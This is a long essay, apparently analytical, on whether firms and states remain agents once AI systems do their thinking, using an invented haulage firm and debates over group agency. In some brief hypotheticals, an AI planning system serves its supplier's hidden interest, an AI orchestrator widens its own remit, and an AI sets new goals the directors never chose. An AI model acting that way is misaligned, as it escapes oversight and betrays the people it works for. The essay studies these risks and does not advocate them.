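# Corporations and States as Agents When AI Does Their Thinking

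## The question and where it comes from

Corporations and states pursue goals. A car maker tries to enter a new market, a government tries to keep its currency stable, and both keep trying even as the people who work for them come and go. People have always done most of the thinking behind such efforts, with help from ledgers, filing systems and, later, computers. AI systems can now take on a growing part of it. If organisations hand that thinking over step by step, it is an open question whether the resulting corporation or state will still have goals, whose goals they will be, and how the people who used to do the thinking will fare.

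Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group at Charles University in Prague on systems that mix humans and AIs, put the question in its present form in May 2024, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. He pointed out that a corporation already runs on a mixture of human thought and spreadsheets, and does much of its information processing outside human brains. He saw no reason why, in some smooth takeoffs (courses of AI progress without a sudden jump), a corporation could not move more and more of its thinking to AI and remain an agent. States could do the same, and individual people might end up with little power.

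Kulveit's claim is more cautious than it may sound. He said that the corporation would continue to be an agent "kind of", and he spoke only of some takeoffs. He also argued from the absence of a counter-argument, which doesn't show that agency would survive. A spreadsheet computes the profit margin on a product, but a person decided that the margin mattered. The history of office computing therefore shows that a corporation can hand its arithmetic to computers and remain an agent, but it is weaker evidence that a corporation could do the same with the choice of its goals.

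Machines may already have taken over more than arithmetic. In *Emergences* (2019), the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis described corporations and nation states as hybrids of technology and people. An employee could once decide not to apply a company policy because it made no sense or was unkind. Now the policy is in code, and the employee often cannot solve the customer's problem even if he wants to. Hillis thinks this loss of human discretion has made large corporations more cohesive, though he offered this as an observation in a round-table discussion, without data.

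Kulveit's group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, made an earlier version of the claim in a footnote to its 2022 founding announcement. The group wrote that corporations, states and the like have a large amount of power and agency, often more than individual humans. It added that in a continuous takeoff this is likely to persist, even if they gradually come to run on machines instead of humans. This is a forecast, so it is a stronger claim than what Kulveit told Filan. The footnote does not cover what happens to individuals, but Kulveit addressed that the same year in *Continuity Assumptions*, where he imagined worlds in which people align every AI system almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on.

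### Super-agents and what they run on

By "agent" Kulveit means something modest. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea of an intentional stance, in which one describes a system by its beliefs and aims instead of its physical parts. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is a very short description of something that would take volumes of physics to write out. Where such a description is short and efficient, Kulveit calls the system an agent. (Philosophers who write about group agents often ask for more.)

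A super-agent is an agent whose parts are themselves agents, such as a corporation with its staff or a state with its officials and citizens. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) applies the idea only where it is useful to treat both layers as agents. A corporation qualifies because it is useful to think of it as having a strategy and beliefs about its market, but a random crowd does not, because we can predict it better from the behaviour of the individuals and the physics of crowding.

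The two halves of Kulveit's claim are compatible only because a group and its members can gain or lose agency separately. His example is a cult, which gains agency while its members lose it and become slightly robotic, carrying out a strategy that benefits the group. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging makes the members more capable. Members can also draw agency away from the group until it weakens or falls apart. So a corporation could stay as purposeful as it is now, or become more so, while the people inside it matter less and less.

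Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has good mathematics for this. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences add up to a collective decision, but has no easy way to express a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. Models of markets and traders cover influence in both directions between levels, but he thinks they allow too narrow a range of interactions. The continuity claim is therefore informal, with no formula for determining when a corporation has stopped being an agent.

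A "substrate" is the physical stuff on which a process runs. In a firm in 1950, the substrate was mostly brains and paper. An AI substrate is the AI systems and computers that process an organisation's information and make its decisions in place of human brains.

### Why the takeoff has to be smooth

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. It also cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval.

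Smoothness depends more on the shape of progress than on its speed. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one in which the arrival of powerful AI roughly follows the path people would have expected from past progress. Kulveit illustrates the point in *Continuity Assumptions* by comparing a cliff that is a true step with one that is a slope so steep it looks like a step from a distance. Only the slope has places to stand between the bottom and the top.

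The question about corporations and states barely arises if one AI system, or whoever owns it, gains overwhelming power within days, because the winner then decides whether existing organisations survive. Kulveit told Filan that much of the older work on AI safety assumed such a "singleton", strong enough to settle every other conflict, and that he does not think the world is on that trajectory. In a smooth takeoff, a firm can hand over one function to AI, watch what happens and then hand over another, while its competitors do the same.

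Some readers of *Continuity Assumptions* doubted that the distinction between continuous change and a jump matters in practice. One imagined an AI that improves continuously from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, which might as well be a jump. Kulveit replied that a system that learned so fast would probably have had strikingly capable predecessors, so the world would already look different, and that developers with decent oversight could stop partway. Another reader argued that a continuous change is effectively a jump once it happens faster than people can observe, decide and act.

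That last remark seems right for organisations, and it suggests a better definition of a smooth takeoff than any curve does. A takeoff is smooth for a corporation if the corporation has time to hand over a function, notice the result and correct it. A board that meets four times a year needs a slower takeoff than a trading desk does. Power must also stay spread out, because a slow takeoff that left one company in charge of everything would be as decisive as a fast one.

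A commenter on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's announcement raised a more hostile objection. The commenter argued that the boundary between AI developers and a single AI system is far more difficult and lethal than any other, and that problems of politics or institutions have little in common with it. If so, the fate of corporations is a side issue, because failure at that boundary would kill everyone first. The group had put significant probability on the opposite view, that the problems interact strongly. For instance, an AI system good at modelling and persuading people would immediately become a matter of politics and geopolitics. The theory of organisations offers no way to decide between these views. The continuity claim assumes that humanity gets past the developers' problem, or at least does not fail at it suddenly.

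### Gradual, but at a different pace in each field

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, make "gradual" more concrete. They expect many AI transitions, at different times in different fields, and divide each field's history into up to three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may help a little. In the cyborg period, teams of humans and AIs outperform either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution becomes negligible or even harmful. Some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period or pass through it quickly.

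In early 2023 they placed chess and go in the AI period, and programming, trading and visual art arguably in the cyborg period. They thought global supply chains had been in the cyborg period for decades, while high-level organisational decisions and "leading a company" were still in the human period.

A comment under the post proposes a test for telling these stages apart, based on the best way to split a project's $1,000 budget between human labour and AI. In the human period, all of it goes to people. In the cyborg period, both get a share, and neither share would fall to zero even if the price of human labour or AI changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, and moving a dollar to people would make the result worse.

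Adding a person to an AI's decisions can make them worse, because the person may not know when to defer to the AI. Another commenter questioned this for chess, where the human partner can always play the engine's move, so the team should never do worse than the engine. That is true if the partner is ideal. But if the human's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and nobody can reliably tell which cases make up the remaining 0.1%, listening to the human does more harm than good. A firm under competitive pressure would have the same reason to remove people from a decision altogether, including people it had kept there as a check.

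A corporation works in many of these fields at once. Its purchasing may be in the AI period while its software development is in the cyborg period and humans still decide its strategy. The firm need not "switch to AI" on any single day, and for years an observer would see a mixture. The 2023 placings put leadership, where an organisation sets its aims, late in the transition. A firm could therefore go through most of the transition with humans still setting its aims, and face the hardest part of the question only at the end.

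### From Hobbes to Runciman

The idea that states and corporations are artificial agents is much older than computing. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes claimed that human art can make an artificial animal, and described the state as an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than a natural man and made to protect him. In the book's second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, he wrote that having a great number of corporations is an infirmity of a state, because they are lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, like worms. He described the sovereign as the soul that gives the state life and motion. When the state can no longer protect its members, he argued, that soul has departed and no longer governs them, just as a dead man's soul no longer governs his carcass.

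In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, brings the comparison up to the present. He argues that modern states and corporations are superhuman machines with human parts, that they remade the conditions of life in a "First Singularity", and that they then built AI. On his reading, Hobbes's state acts but does not think, and it is no cleverer than the people in it. It is designed to run under a wise ruler or a fool, so long as somebody is in charge. This partly supports Kulveit's scenario, since a machine with interchangeable parts looks like one that could take AI parts too. But AI would be the first part to supply judgement that does not come from human beings. Runciman notes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change that. However, he mostly pictures AI as a further kind of agent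 that competes or allies with the older ones, whereas in Kulveit's scenario the older agents use AI to think.

### One firm, several questions

Whether an organisation's agency survives is more than one question, and an invented firm helps to distinguish them. Tolland Freight arranges road haulage and has 300 staff. Its founder left it with a few settled habits: it pays small hauliers within ten days, refuses to carry weapons, and prefers steady regional trade to growth. Over nine years, AI systems take over dispatch, then pricing, credit checks and hiring, and finally the annual plan. Staff leave and nobody replaces them. Two directors remain, and they sign what the planning system drafts. The firm's registration, name and bank account have not changed.

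Whether Tolland is still an agent depends on whether its behaviour forms one coherent pursuit of goals. Suppose the pricing system cuts rates to win new customers, the credit system turns those customers away, and no person or program reconciles the two. Money still moves through the account, but Tolland has become more like the crowd, because we can no longer predict its behaviour from what it "wants".

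Suppose instead that Tolland acts coherently and is formidable. It now pays hauliers after ninety days, carries whatever earns most and is buying up rivals on two continents. Tolland is plainly an agent, but it is doubtful that it is the same agent as before, because its goals, commitments and ways of deciding did not carry over. Human firms also change their ways, so it is hard to say how much change, and of what kind, makes a firm a different agent.

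Or suppose that Tolland keeps all its old habits, but the supplier of its planning system has tuned the system to favour warehouses in which the supplier owns a stake. A customer would notice no change. Tolland is still coherent and recognisably itself, but it is no longer an independent agent, one that acts on its own goals rather than those of an AI system, a supplier or a few people. The directors could also end its independence by quietly running the firm for themselves, with no staff left to object.

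Kulveit asserts that such organisations could still be agents. His talk of agents that "continue" suggests that they would also be the same agents as before, though he does not argue for this. He does not discuss independence in the interview.

The companies register lists the same legal person for all three Tollands. A legal person is an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, whether or not it is in fact an agent. Legal standing is therefore separate from agency. An organisation can remain a legal person after it has lost every coherent purpose, and a system can pursue goals with great skill without being one.

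What happens to individual people is another separate question. Tolland might pass every test of survival yet leave its former dispatchers without work and its hauliers with nobody to bargain with. A strong super-agent also need not be bad for people. When Hillis warned that corporations and states already pursue goals of their own, the psychologist Alison Gopnik answered that people had on average become healthier and safer since industrialisation, as these organisations grew powerful. Hillis replied that the outcome depended on the balance of power, which technology might be shifting. Throughout the period Gopnik described, the organisations needed people to do their thinking. Kulveit suspects that much of their decent treatment of people depends on that need, as it seems to in states funded by their citizens' work rather than by oil.

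## What makes a corporation or a state an agent

To judge whether Tolland Freight is still an agent once AI systems run it, we need to know what made it an agent when 300 people worked there. The best-known answer comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) states it as three conditions. An agent has representational states, which encode how it takes the world to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like the world to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

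In List's example, he wants a cup of tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and so goes there. A firm can act in the same way. Tolland forecasts that diesel will become more expensive, its budget caps fuel costs, and so its purchasing office signs a fixed-price contract. The conditions for agency do not include having a brain or being conscious. List thinks that animals, autonomous robots and organised groups can all meet them, and that agents range from very simple to very complex.

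### Why a board can hold a view that most directors reject

If a firm has beliefs, they may not simply be whatever most of its directors believe. Majority views on connected questions can contradict one another even when each director's own views are consistent. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma, and it can arise with as few as three directors.

Suppose that Tolland's board is considering a refrigerated delivery service. All three directors accept that the firm should launch it if and only if there is demand and the firm can finance it. They vote like this:

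| | There is demand | We can finance it | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | yes | yes | yes |
| Brandt | yes | no | no |
| Castro | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent. Brandt doubts that Tolland can finance the service and Castro doubts that there is demand, so both vote against the launch. But the majority decisions are inconsistent, because the board has now decided that there is demand, that it can finance the service, that it should launch if both are true, and that it should not launch. If a lender asks why Tolland is holding back, nobody can give a reason that the board has not already voted down. So a group that decides every question by majority vote can end up with beliefs it cannot act on, even if all its members are sensible.

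One remedy is a premise-based procedure, in which the directors vote only on demand and finance and the board adopts whatever follows. Both pass, so Tolland launches. The board is consistent again, but it now holds a view that two of its three directors reject. If the directors instead voted only on the launch, the board would respect the majority but have no reasons for its decision. It would then have little to guide it next month, when it has to decide whether to lease refrigerated lorries for another purpose.

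Now suppose that Castro changes her mind about both reasons and thinks there is demand but no money. She still opposes the launch, so the directors still split one to two on it. But a majority now thinks the money isn't there, so the premise-based procedure produces a decision against the launch. The board's decision has changed even though the number of directors for and against the launch has not. List uses formal impossibility results to make the general point that the members' attitudes, taken all together, may determine the group's attitudes, but the group's view on a question is not in general a function of the members' views on that same question.

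List notes that in extreme cases no member shares the group's view. Suppose the launch also requires a licence, and Ahmed doubts only the demand, Brandt only the finance and Castro only the licence. Each of the three requirements passes by two votes to one, so the procedure commits Tolland to a launch that every director opposes.

Real directors would probably notice this and adjourn, and boards whose members mostly agree can decide by simple majority for years without contradicting themselves. The dilemma therefore shows only that a group needs some way to override its majorities if it wants consistent views, not that every board has a mind of its own. When a group does this, part of the firm's thinking happens in the procedure rather than in any director's head. This slightly supports Kulveit's claim, because a procedure can run on a computer. But the procedure only combines judgements,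 which three people still make in this example.

### Decision structures and the view from outside

The philosopher Peter French had also looked for the corporation's agency in its procedures. As Fourie (2026) summarises his idea in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational flow chart and rules for making corporate decisions. Together they subordinate and combine the intentions and acts of individual people into a decision of the corporation. They also let us describe what those people do as an act of the corporation. Three people raised their hands in a meeting room, and under the rules this meant that Tolland had decided to launch a service.

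A corporation's flow chart lists posts rather than people, which explains how the corporation carries on when its staff leave. Nothing in the chart obviously requires the credit controller to be human. However, the structure French described combines the intentions of persons. If software fills most of the posts, either it supplies something close enough to an intention, or the structure has fewer intentions to combine. French's account makes it easy to describe AI replacing staff, but it doesn't show that the corporation would still be an agent afterwards.

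Kulveit's working test is Dennett's intentional stance, which is based only on behaviour and not on the flow chart. Dennett, as quoted by List, counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. "Voluminously" matters because one lucky prediction does not make something an agent. List compares this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot distinguish its answers from a person's. An entity that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the other.

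List treats passing such a test as good evidence that an entity meets the three conditions. Whether it meets them is a further fact about the entity, so he thinks there is more to being an agent than passing the test. List (2025) adds in *Can AI systems have free will?* that many people will find Dennett's definition too interpretivist, because it makes agency depend largely on how an observer interprets the entity.

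The disagreement could matter for a firm that runs on AI. Suppose Tolland keeps hauling regional freight for years only because old contracts tie it to the region. An observer who assumes it "prefers" steady regional trade will predict its behavior well as long as the contracts last. For Dennett, that success is much of what makes the preference real. On List's view, examining how the firm works internally might show that it never had that goal.

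In his essay on free will, List also requires that an agent's beliefs and goals be the difference-making causes of what it does. We can use this condition to examine a firm's internal workings. If Tolland's directors rewrote its mission statement and the planning system carried on exactly as before, that would show that the original statement had not been the firm's goal.

### From a crowd to a state

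On all the accounts, a crowd of pedestrians is not an agent, because it has no common store of beliefs, no decision procedure and no aim. Acting together isn't enough either. When workers strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, List still attributes agency to the individuals, even if they share an intention. A trade union with a rulebook and an executive committee, however, can be an agent. Fourie mentions that the philosopher Virginia Held similarly thought a collective with a decision procedure can bear moral responsibility, unlike a random collection of people.

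A market resembles an agent more than a crowd does, but it is not one. Its prices respond to news about harvests and wars, so they carry information about the world much as beliefs do. However, a market has no goal, and no rule turns a day's trades into a decision by the market as a whole. "The market wants a rate cut" describes what many traders have bet on, and an analyst who knows their positions does not need the phrase. The company that runs the exchange is an agent, because it has a board and its own targets.

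Group agency probably comes in degrees. A university film society with a constitution, a committee of five and a few hundred pounds is a borderline case. It meets List's conditions in a small way, since its minutes record what it believes about attendance, its constitution states its aim, and its committee books the films. It also has a decision structure in French's sense. But the intentional stance adds little if one can predict nearly everything the society does by asking its president. The stance would add more if the committee began to bind itself by votes and past decisions, because its views could then differ from the president's.

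A ministry passes all of these tests. It has files, forecasts, a budget, a chain of command, and habits that outlast any official. It is also part of a larger agent, and it may want things that the government as a whole does not, such as more money or a say in another ministry's business. A ministry that moved its work to AI could keep these aims and become harder for the cabinet to control, or it could lose them and just follow orders, and its flow chart might look the same either way.

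States are among List's main examples. Scholars of international relations apply rational-actor models to them, and have often analysed the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. In his view, a state can be an agent even when its citizens or officials deeply disagree, as long as we still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall. By this standard, a country with a bitterly divided parliament can be one agent, but a country where two rival governments command separate armies probably isn't.

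It is less clear who belongs to the agent. Pettit (2023) says that the bodies that govern societies and represent them abroad are group agents. If the agent consists only of those bodies, it governs citizens but does not include them, so they could lose all their influence without the agent losing any part. If the agent is the whole society, organised through its institutions, the same loss would change the agent itself. The idea of a super-agent made up of officials and citizens depends on this wider reading. A state that ran on AI might therefore survive as an agent under the narrow reading but not under the wider one.

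Moral agency has even stricter requirements. *Persons, Agents, and Machines* (Lampert, 2021) reports an argument by the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum that a government can be a free moral agent in its own right, though most states will not qualify. Applbaum holds that a state can legitimately rule free moral agents only if it is itself a free group moral agent. List's three conditions are much easier to meet, since even a tyranny can have accurate beliefs, firm goals and the means to act on them.

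Pettit holds that a set of people becomes a corporate person by undertaking to reason as a collective. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, objects that it is hard to see how a set of people could do this unless it were already an agent. An existing corporation that moves its thinking to AI does not face this problem in the same form, because it is already organised. A new organisation made up of AI systems from the start might face it, unless its designers impose the collective reasoning from outside.

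### Whether only people have intentions

Some philosophers think all of this takes a manner of speaking too seriously. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, sorts their views into three kinds and rejects them all. Some see group agents as expressive fictions and hold that talk of what a company wants is metaphor. Others see them as pragmatic fictions and hold that the agency belongs to particular individuals, so that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for the intentions of its managers or shareholders. Still others see them as theoretical fictions and hold that social science could do without group agents.

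Fourie thinks that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez made the strongest sustained objection. Velasquez argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, whose intentions the corporation shapes and carries out. He later sharpened this by distinguishing intrinsic from "as-if" intentionality. A person has intrinsic intentionality because her beliefs and purposes literally reside in her conscious mind. A group has only the as-if kind. We attribute intentions to it either by analogy to a person or because of a declaration, typically in law, that we should treat it as if it had them.

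Others object on moral grounds. Shortly after the Second World War, amid debate over whether the German people as a whole were responsible for the war's atrocities, the philosopher Lewis argued that respecting the dignity of individuals requires accepting that only individuals act and answer for their actions.

List replies that we cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave unless we treat them as agents. If we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Physicists accept gravity and electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. Economists model firms as rational actors, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

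This is a good answer to people who think our theories don't need group agents, but it is less effective against Velasquez. It shows that we need to talk about corporate intentions, which Velasquez can accept while denying that corporations have conscious minds. List does not claim that they do. The two disagree about what an intention is, and no fact about how companies behave seems likely to settle that.

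It is also not obvious that we need to treat firms as agents. For some purposes, economists instead analyse a firm as owners and managers with conflicting interests. The political theorist Lars Moen disputes this need, arguing that groups can form false beliefs and that treating them as agents will then not help us explain or predict their behaviour.

Tolland's board shows one way this could happen. Brandt opposes the refrigerated service because he thinks the firm cannot afford it. Under the premise-based procedure, he will lose if he votes sincerely, because Ahmed and Castro will outvote him on finance. So he votes, insincerely, that there is no demand. The board then rejects the demand premise by two votes to one, which blocks the launch. Tolland's official belief is now that there is no demand, although two of its three directors think there is. An observer who treats Tolland as an agent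 that weighs evidence will expect it to reconsider when orders start coming in, unless the observer knows what Brandt is doing.

A realist could answer that people have false beliefs too, and we can still predict what they do from what they believe. But if the group's errors come from its members' tactics, we have to look at the members to know which errors to expect. The objection would be much weaker if AI systems with no private aims replaced the directors, because they would have no reason to misreport. The AI-run firm would then be a better candidate for group agency than the human-run one. Whether AI systems would report honestly to each other is a separate question.

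Velasquez's view has nearly the opposite implication. If actions originate only in conscious members, then a firm full of people contains real intentions even though it has none of its own. If software that is not conscious replaced those people, no intentions would remain anywhere in the firm. It could still buy, sell and sue as reliably as before, but it would only behave as if someone in it had intentions. Sceptics about group agency therefore also have reason to care about the transition.

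The claim that a group agent is a pragmatic fiction also becomes more pressing when AI does the thinking. If Tolland's decisions really came from the supplier of its planning system, "Tolland wants warehouses in the north" would be shorthand for what the supplier wants. Realists about group agents could accept this, because they hold only that some groups are agents in their own right. A particular firm might instead be a front for someone else.

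### Group agents as AI that runs on people

Besides defending group agents, List suggests that we can see them as a special case of AI, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures, institutions and voting systems that we can understand as computations running in a society. On this view, Tolland's premise-based procedure is a short program, and the directors are the hardware that runs it.

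This account rests on functionalism, the view that something is a mind or an agent because of how its internal states work together, not what it is made of. If that is right, the same kind of agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological, as in humans and other animals; electronic, as in robots; and social, as in firms and states. List expects the boundaries between them to blur, partly because of technologically augmented social systems. In 2021 he described human-like AI as elusive, but by August 2025 he wrote that strong AI, meaning AI with something like the flexibility of human intelligence, was increasingly becoming a reality.

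This is probably the best philosophical support for Kulveit's continuity claim. If agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, there is no obstacle in principle to replacing people with AI. But the argument shows only that some arrangement of AI systems could be an agent, not that replacing Tolland's staff one department at a time would produce such an arrangement. The result could instead be a firm whose pricing and credit systems work against each other.

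List says the parallel between group agents and AI systems is limited, because people constitute a group agent but typically only cause an AI system to exist and run. A group can act only if some of its members act, and what it does depends on what they do under its rules. An AI system can operate with little or no human input once someone has switched it on. Its designers influence its decisions, but those decisions are not made up of theirs. List compares the designer to a parent, who does a great deal to shape a child but cannot normally take responsibility for what that child does as an adult.

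A corporation that moves its thinking to AI would cross this line. At the start, Tolland's decisions consist of what its people do, and if they all stay at home, Tolland does nothing. By the end, AI systems that people chose and installed make the decisions. Tolland still has parts, so it may still be a composite agent, but its people have become something like its designers or its customers. In List's framework, Tolland can remain an agent throughout this change. The framework also makes the worry that people will lose their place more precise, since they would go from being what the agent is made of to being one influence on it among others.

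Some philosophers would deny that AI systems are agents at all. Enactivists, as Fourie describes them, ground agency in the organisation of living things. They require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to have norms that follow from its own conditions of existence, and to actively regulate its interactions with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these conditions to current large language models and concluded that the models are not agents. A firm arguably comes closer to meeting the conditions, because it has to stay solvent to go on existing and adjusts its behaviour to do so. A corporation might then be more of an agent than any of the AI systems that run it. An enactivist who insists on biological life would deny that either is an agent.

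*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024) treats states as a guide to how systems of many AIs might behave, since both unite different kinds of intelligence to achieve superhuman goals. It also warns that computing could endanger states themselves by reducing the number of people who take part in their decisions. The paper argues that these people's preferences are part of what constrains a state.

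### The missing mathematics of agents inside agents

List's conditions apply to both Tolland and Brandt, but they don't cover how an agent and its parts affect each other. Kulveit wants to fill this gap with a theory of hierarchical agency. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict and cooperation before game theory. People knew a good deal about both, but the knowledge was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics, and he suspects that most of these people did not expect mathematics to help.

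Game theory puts all players on one level. It can model Tolland and Brandt as two players bargaining over Brandt's salary, but it then leaves out that Brandt is part of Tolland, and that a change in him is therefore also a change in Tolland.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets three requirements for a better theory. It should use the same type of mathematical object at every level, so that the same type can represent both an employee and the company. It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of its parts. And its objects should represent intentionality, meaning they have something like beliefs and goals.

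Social choice theory fails the requirement about types because its inputs are agents, the directors, but its output is a list of positions. Such a list has no means of detecting that Brandt votes insincerely, or of replacing him. Kulveit's own example of an inadequate theory is one in which agents vote and produce a "contract" rather than an agent. Social choice theory is still the right tool for analysing the three directors' vote, because it shows exactly when majorities contradict each other and what must be given up under each remedy.

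In the market models that Kulveit finds too narrow, traders move the price, and the price influences them only through their gains and losses, which change how much weight each trader's opinion carries in the next round. A corporation also influences its staff by training them, promoting those who share its outlook, and giving them reasons to identify with it.

Kulveit mentions two approaches that come closer. He thinks Cartesian Frames, by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, goes roughly in the right direction, but he finds its objects better suited to representing actions than beliefs or goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes both perception and action as ways to bring an agent's predictions and the world into agreement. Kulveit likes that it tries to express everything as one type, roughly "beliefs", and that in some versions predictions and control flow both up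 and down between levels. A company's wish for loyal staff could then be a goal-like belief about the level below. He would eventually like a theory that can express what it means for a larger agent to be kind to its parts.

One reader of the post agreed that the question "when can a system of agents be regarded as a single agent" needs an answer, but was not fully convinced by the hierarchical frame and disliked the format, a dialogue between Kulveit and the AI model Claude. The reader proposed a toy model instead. An agent picks a decision d, and the outcome o depends on d and on the state of the world w through a known process G. We can credit the agent with a belief ζ and a utility function u if its actual decision is the only one that maximises the expected value of u(o), where w follows ζ(d) and o follows G(d, w). The same test applies to any set of agents if we treat their joint choice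 as one decision.

Two players can each have individual intent without having collective intent. Suppose each chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both toss. Each may have its own reason to toss. A player who wants to match the other, and thinks the other would counter any definite choice, does best to toss. But the pair has no aim, because two tosses make all four results equally likely, and the pair could do at least as well by directly choosing whichever result it preferred. If both players make definite choices, the pair has collective intent as well.

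The model gives a precise account of how parts can be agents while the whole is not. But its standard for collective intent is far too low. Two strangers who each happen to call heads meet it, because we can always invent a utility function that ranks that result first. A single decision is too little evidence, which is why Dennett asked for voluminous prediction. The commenter called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents.

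Other readers questioned whether one formalism could cover every level. One pointed to physics, where large-scale behaviour can follow different rules from that of the parts. Another thought that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind, and expected the same to be true for early AI systems built on language models. If so, a theory of hierarchical agency might fit corporations and states and little else, but that would still be enough for the question about Tolland.

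One commenter suggested replacing the idea of a full agent with a spectrum, since companies and countries seem somewhat less agent-like than people. The commenter added that game theory usually assumes a fixed set of players, while real organisations form, dissolve and change all the time. More speculatively, the commenter wondered whether some agents made of parts could be suspended or moved to a different substrate.

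## How organisations move their decisions onto AI

Firms that "run on AI" can differ greatly in what they have handed over, from typing up invoices to choosing which business to be in. AI can take four roles in an organisation. When AI carries out tasks, a person has already decided what to do. When AI advises, it forecasts or recommends, and a person chooses. When AI decides within set goals, people say what counts as a good result and the AI chooses how to get it. When AI sets the goals, it also decides what counts as a good result.

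These uses of AI match List's conditions for agency fairly well. Carrying out tasks is part of how a firm acts, advice shapes what it believes, and setting goals shapes what it wants. Making decisions within set goals links those beliefs and wants to action. An organisation thinks with AI once AI systems supply some of its beliefs, choices or goals. If a firm's software only prints and posts what people have decided, the firm is not yet thinking with AI.

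### One diesel contract

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) breaks a company's action into a trigger that starts the process, a decision about what to do, and an execution that changes something the company depends on, such as its machines, customer relations or choice of suppliers. A control step, such as an approval or an inspection, can follow the decision, the execution or both. People, AI systems or both can handle each step.

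For example, Tolland Freight needs a new diesel contract because its current one runs out in sixty days. Three suppliers make offers, and somebody has to choose one, then sign, order and pay. A director may look over the choice before anyone signs, and a clerk may check the deliveries against the invoices.

| What Tolland has handed over | Who notices that a contract is due | Who chooses the supplier | Who signs, orders and pays | Who says what a good contract is |
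|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out tasks | Manager | Manager | AI | Directors |
| Advising | Manager or AI | Manager, from the AI's ranking | Manager or AI | Directors |
| Deciding within set goals | AI | AI | AI | Directors |
| Setting the goals | AI | AI | AI | AI |

At first, the purchasing manager picks the second-cheapest supplier because its tankers got through in last winter's snow, and the AI draws up the paperwork. A few years later, the AI forecasts diesel prices and ranks the offers with the cheapest first, but the manager can still overrule the ranking because they remember which supplier delivered in the snow. Later still, the directors tell the system to keep fuel costs down and never let a depot run dry, and it picks a supplier and signs the contract. In the last row, the system calculates that Tolland would earn more by trading fuel than by hauling freight, and starts signing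 trading contracts instead.

Marx and colleagues treat the clarity of the goal as one of the features of a problem that help determine who should handle it, along with how routine the problem is, how much harm a mistake would do and how many options there are. Their scheme has no separate step for goals. Tolland's contract is routine and has few options and a measurable goal, so it would probably go to the AI. They recommend leaving the AI in charge of checking the paint on car parts and adding a human check when a new part comes in. They recommend that people and AI share the work of choosing the site of a new factory, partly because dealing with the people affected requires a feel for social norms. They observed both problems in manufacturing companies, but they use the cases to illustrate their recommendations, not to test them.

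The scheme also includes an "orchestrator", which may be a person or an AI, to decide who makes which decisions. If a firm's orchestrator is an AI, a list of the firm's automated tasks would understate how much it has handed over, because the AI could widen its own remit.

The line between advice and decision is probably the easiest to cross without noticing. Suppose Tolland's purchasing manager approves 200 contracts a week and has accepted the AI's first choice every time since March. If she would no longer catch a bad recommendation, the AI is making the decisions and she is only clicking to approve them, even though its official role is to advise her. Tolland could test this by slipping in a few bad recommendations and counting how many she stops.

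People also never set goals completely. The instruction "Keep costs down and never run dry" leaves open how much Tolland should pay to make a shortage slightly less likely. A manager settles that from habit and experience, while an AI settles it according to the tendencies it acquired in training. Each such choice is small, but an AI that makes thousands of them a year could end up giving the firm a goal that its directors neither chose nor agreed to let the AI set.

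Handing a function over to AI may also be hard to undo. Marx and colleagues warn of "uninvention", the loss of human skill and knowledge when a company automates a process without fully understanding it. They suggest that AI systems should sometimes give work back to people, even when the AI could do all of it, so that people stay able to step in. For organisations, a smooth transition leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, and correcting them may require the lost skills. Tolland might notice in good time that its purchasing has gone wrong, but have no employees left who know how to buy diesel. However, keeping people in practice costs money, and a rival that doesn't do so can charge less.

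### Firms that trade with one another

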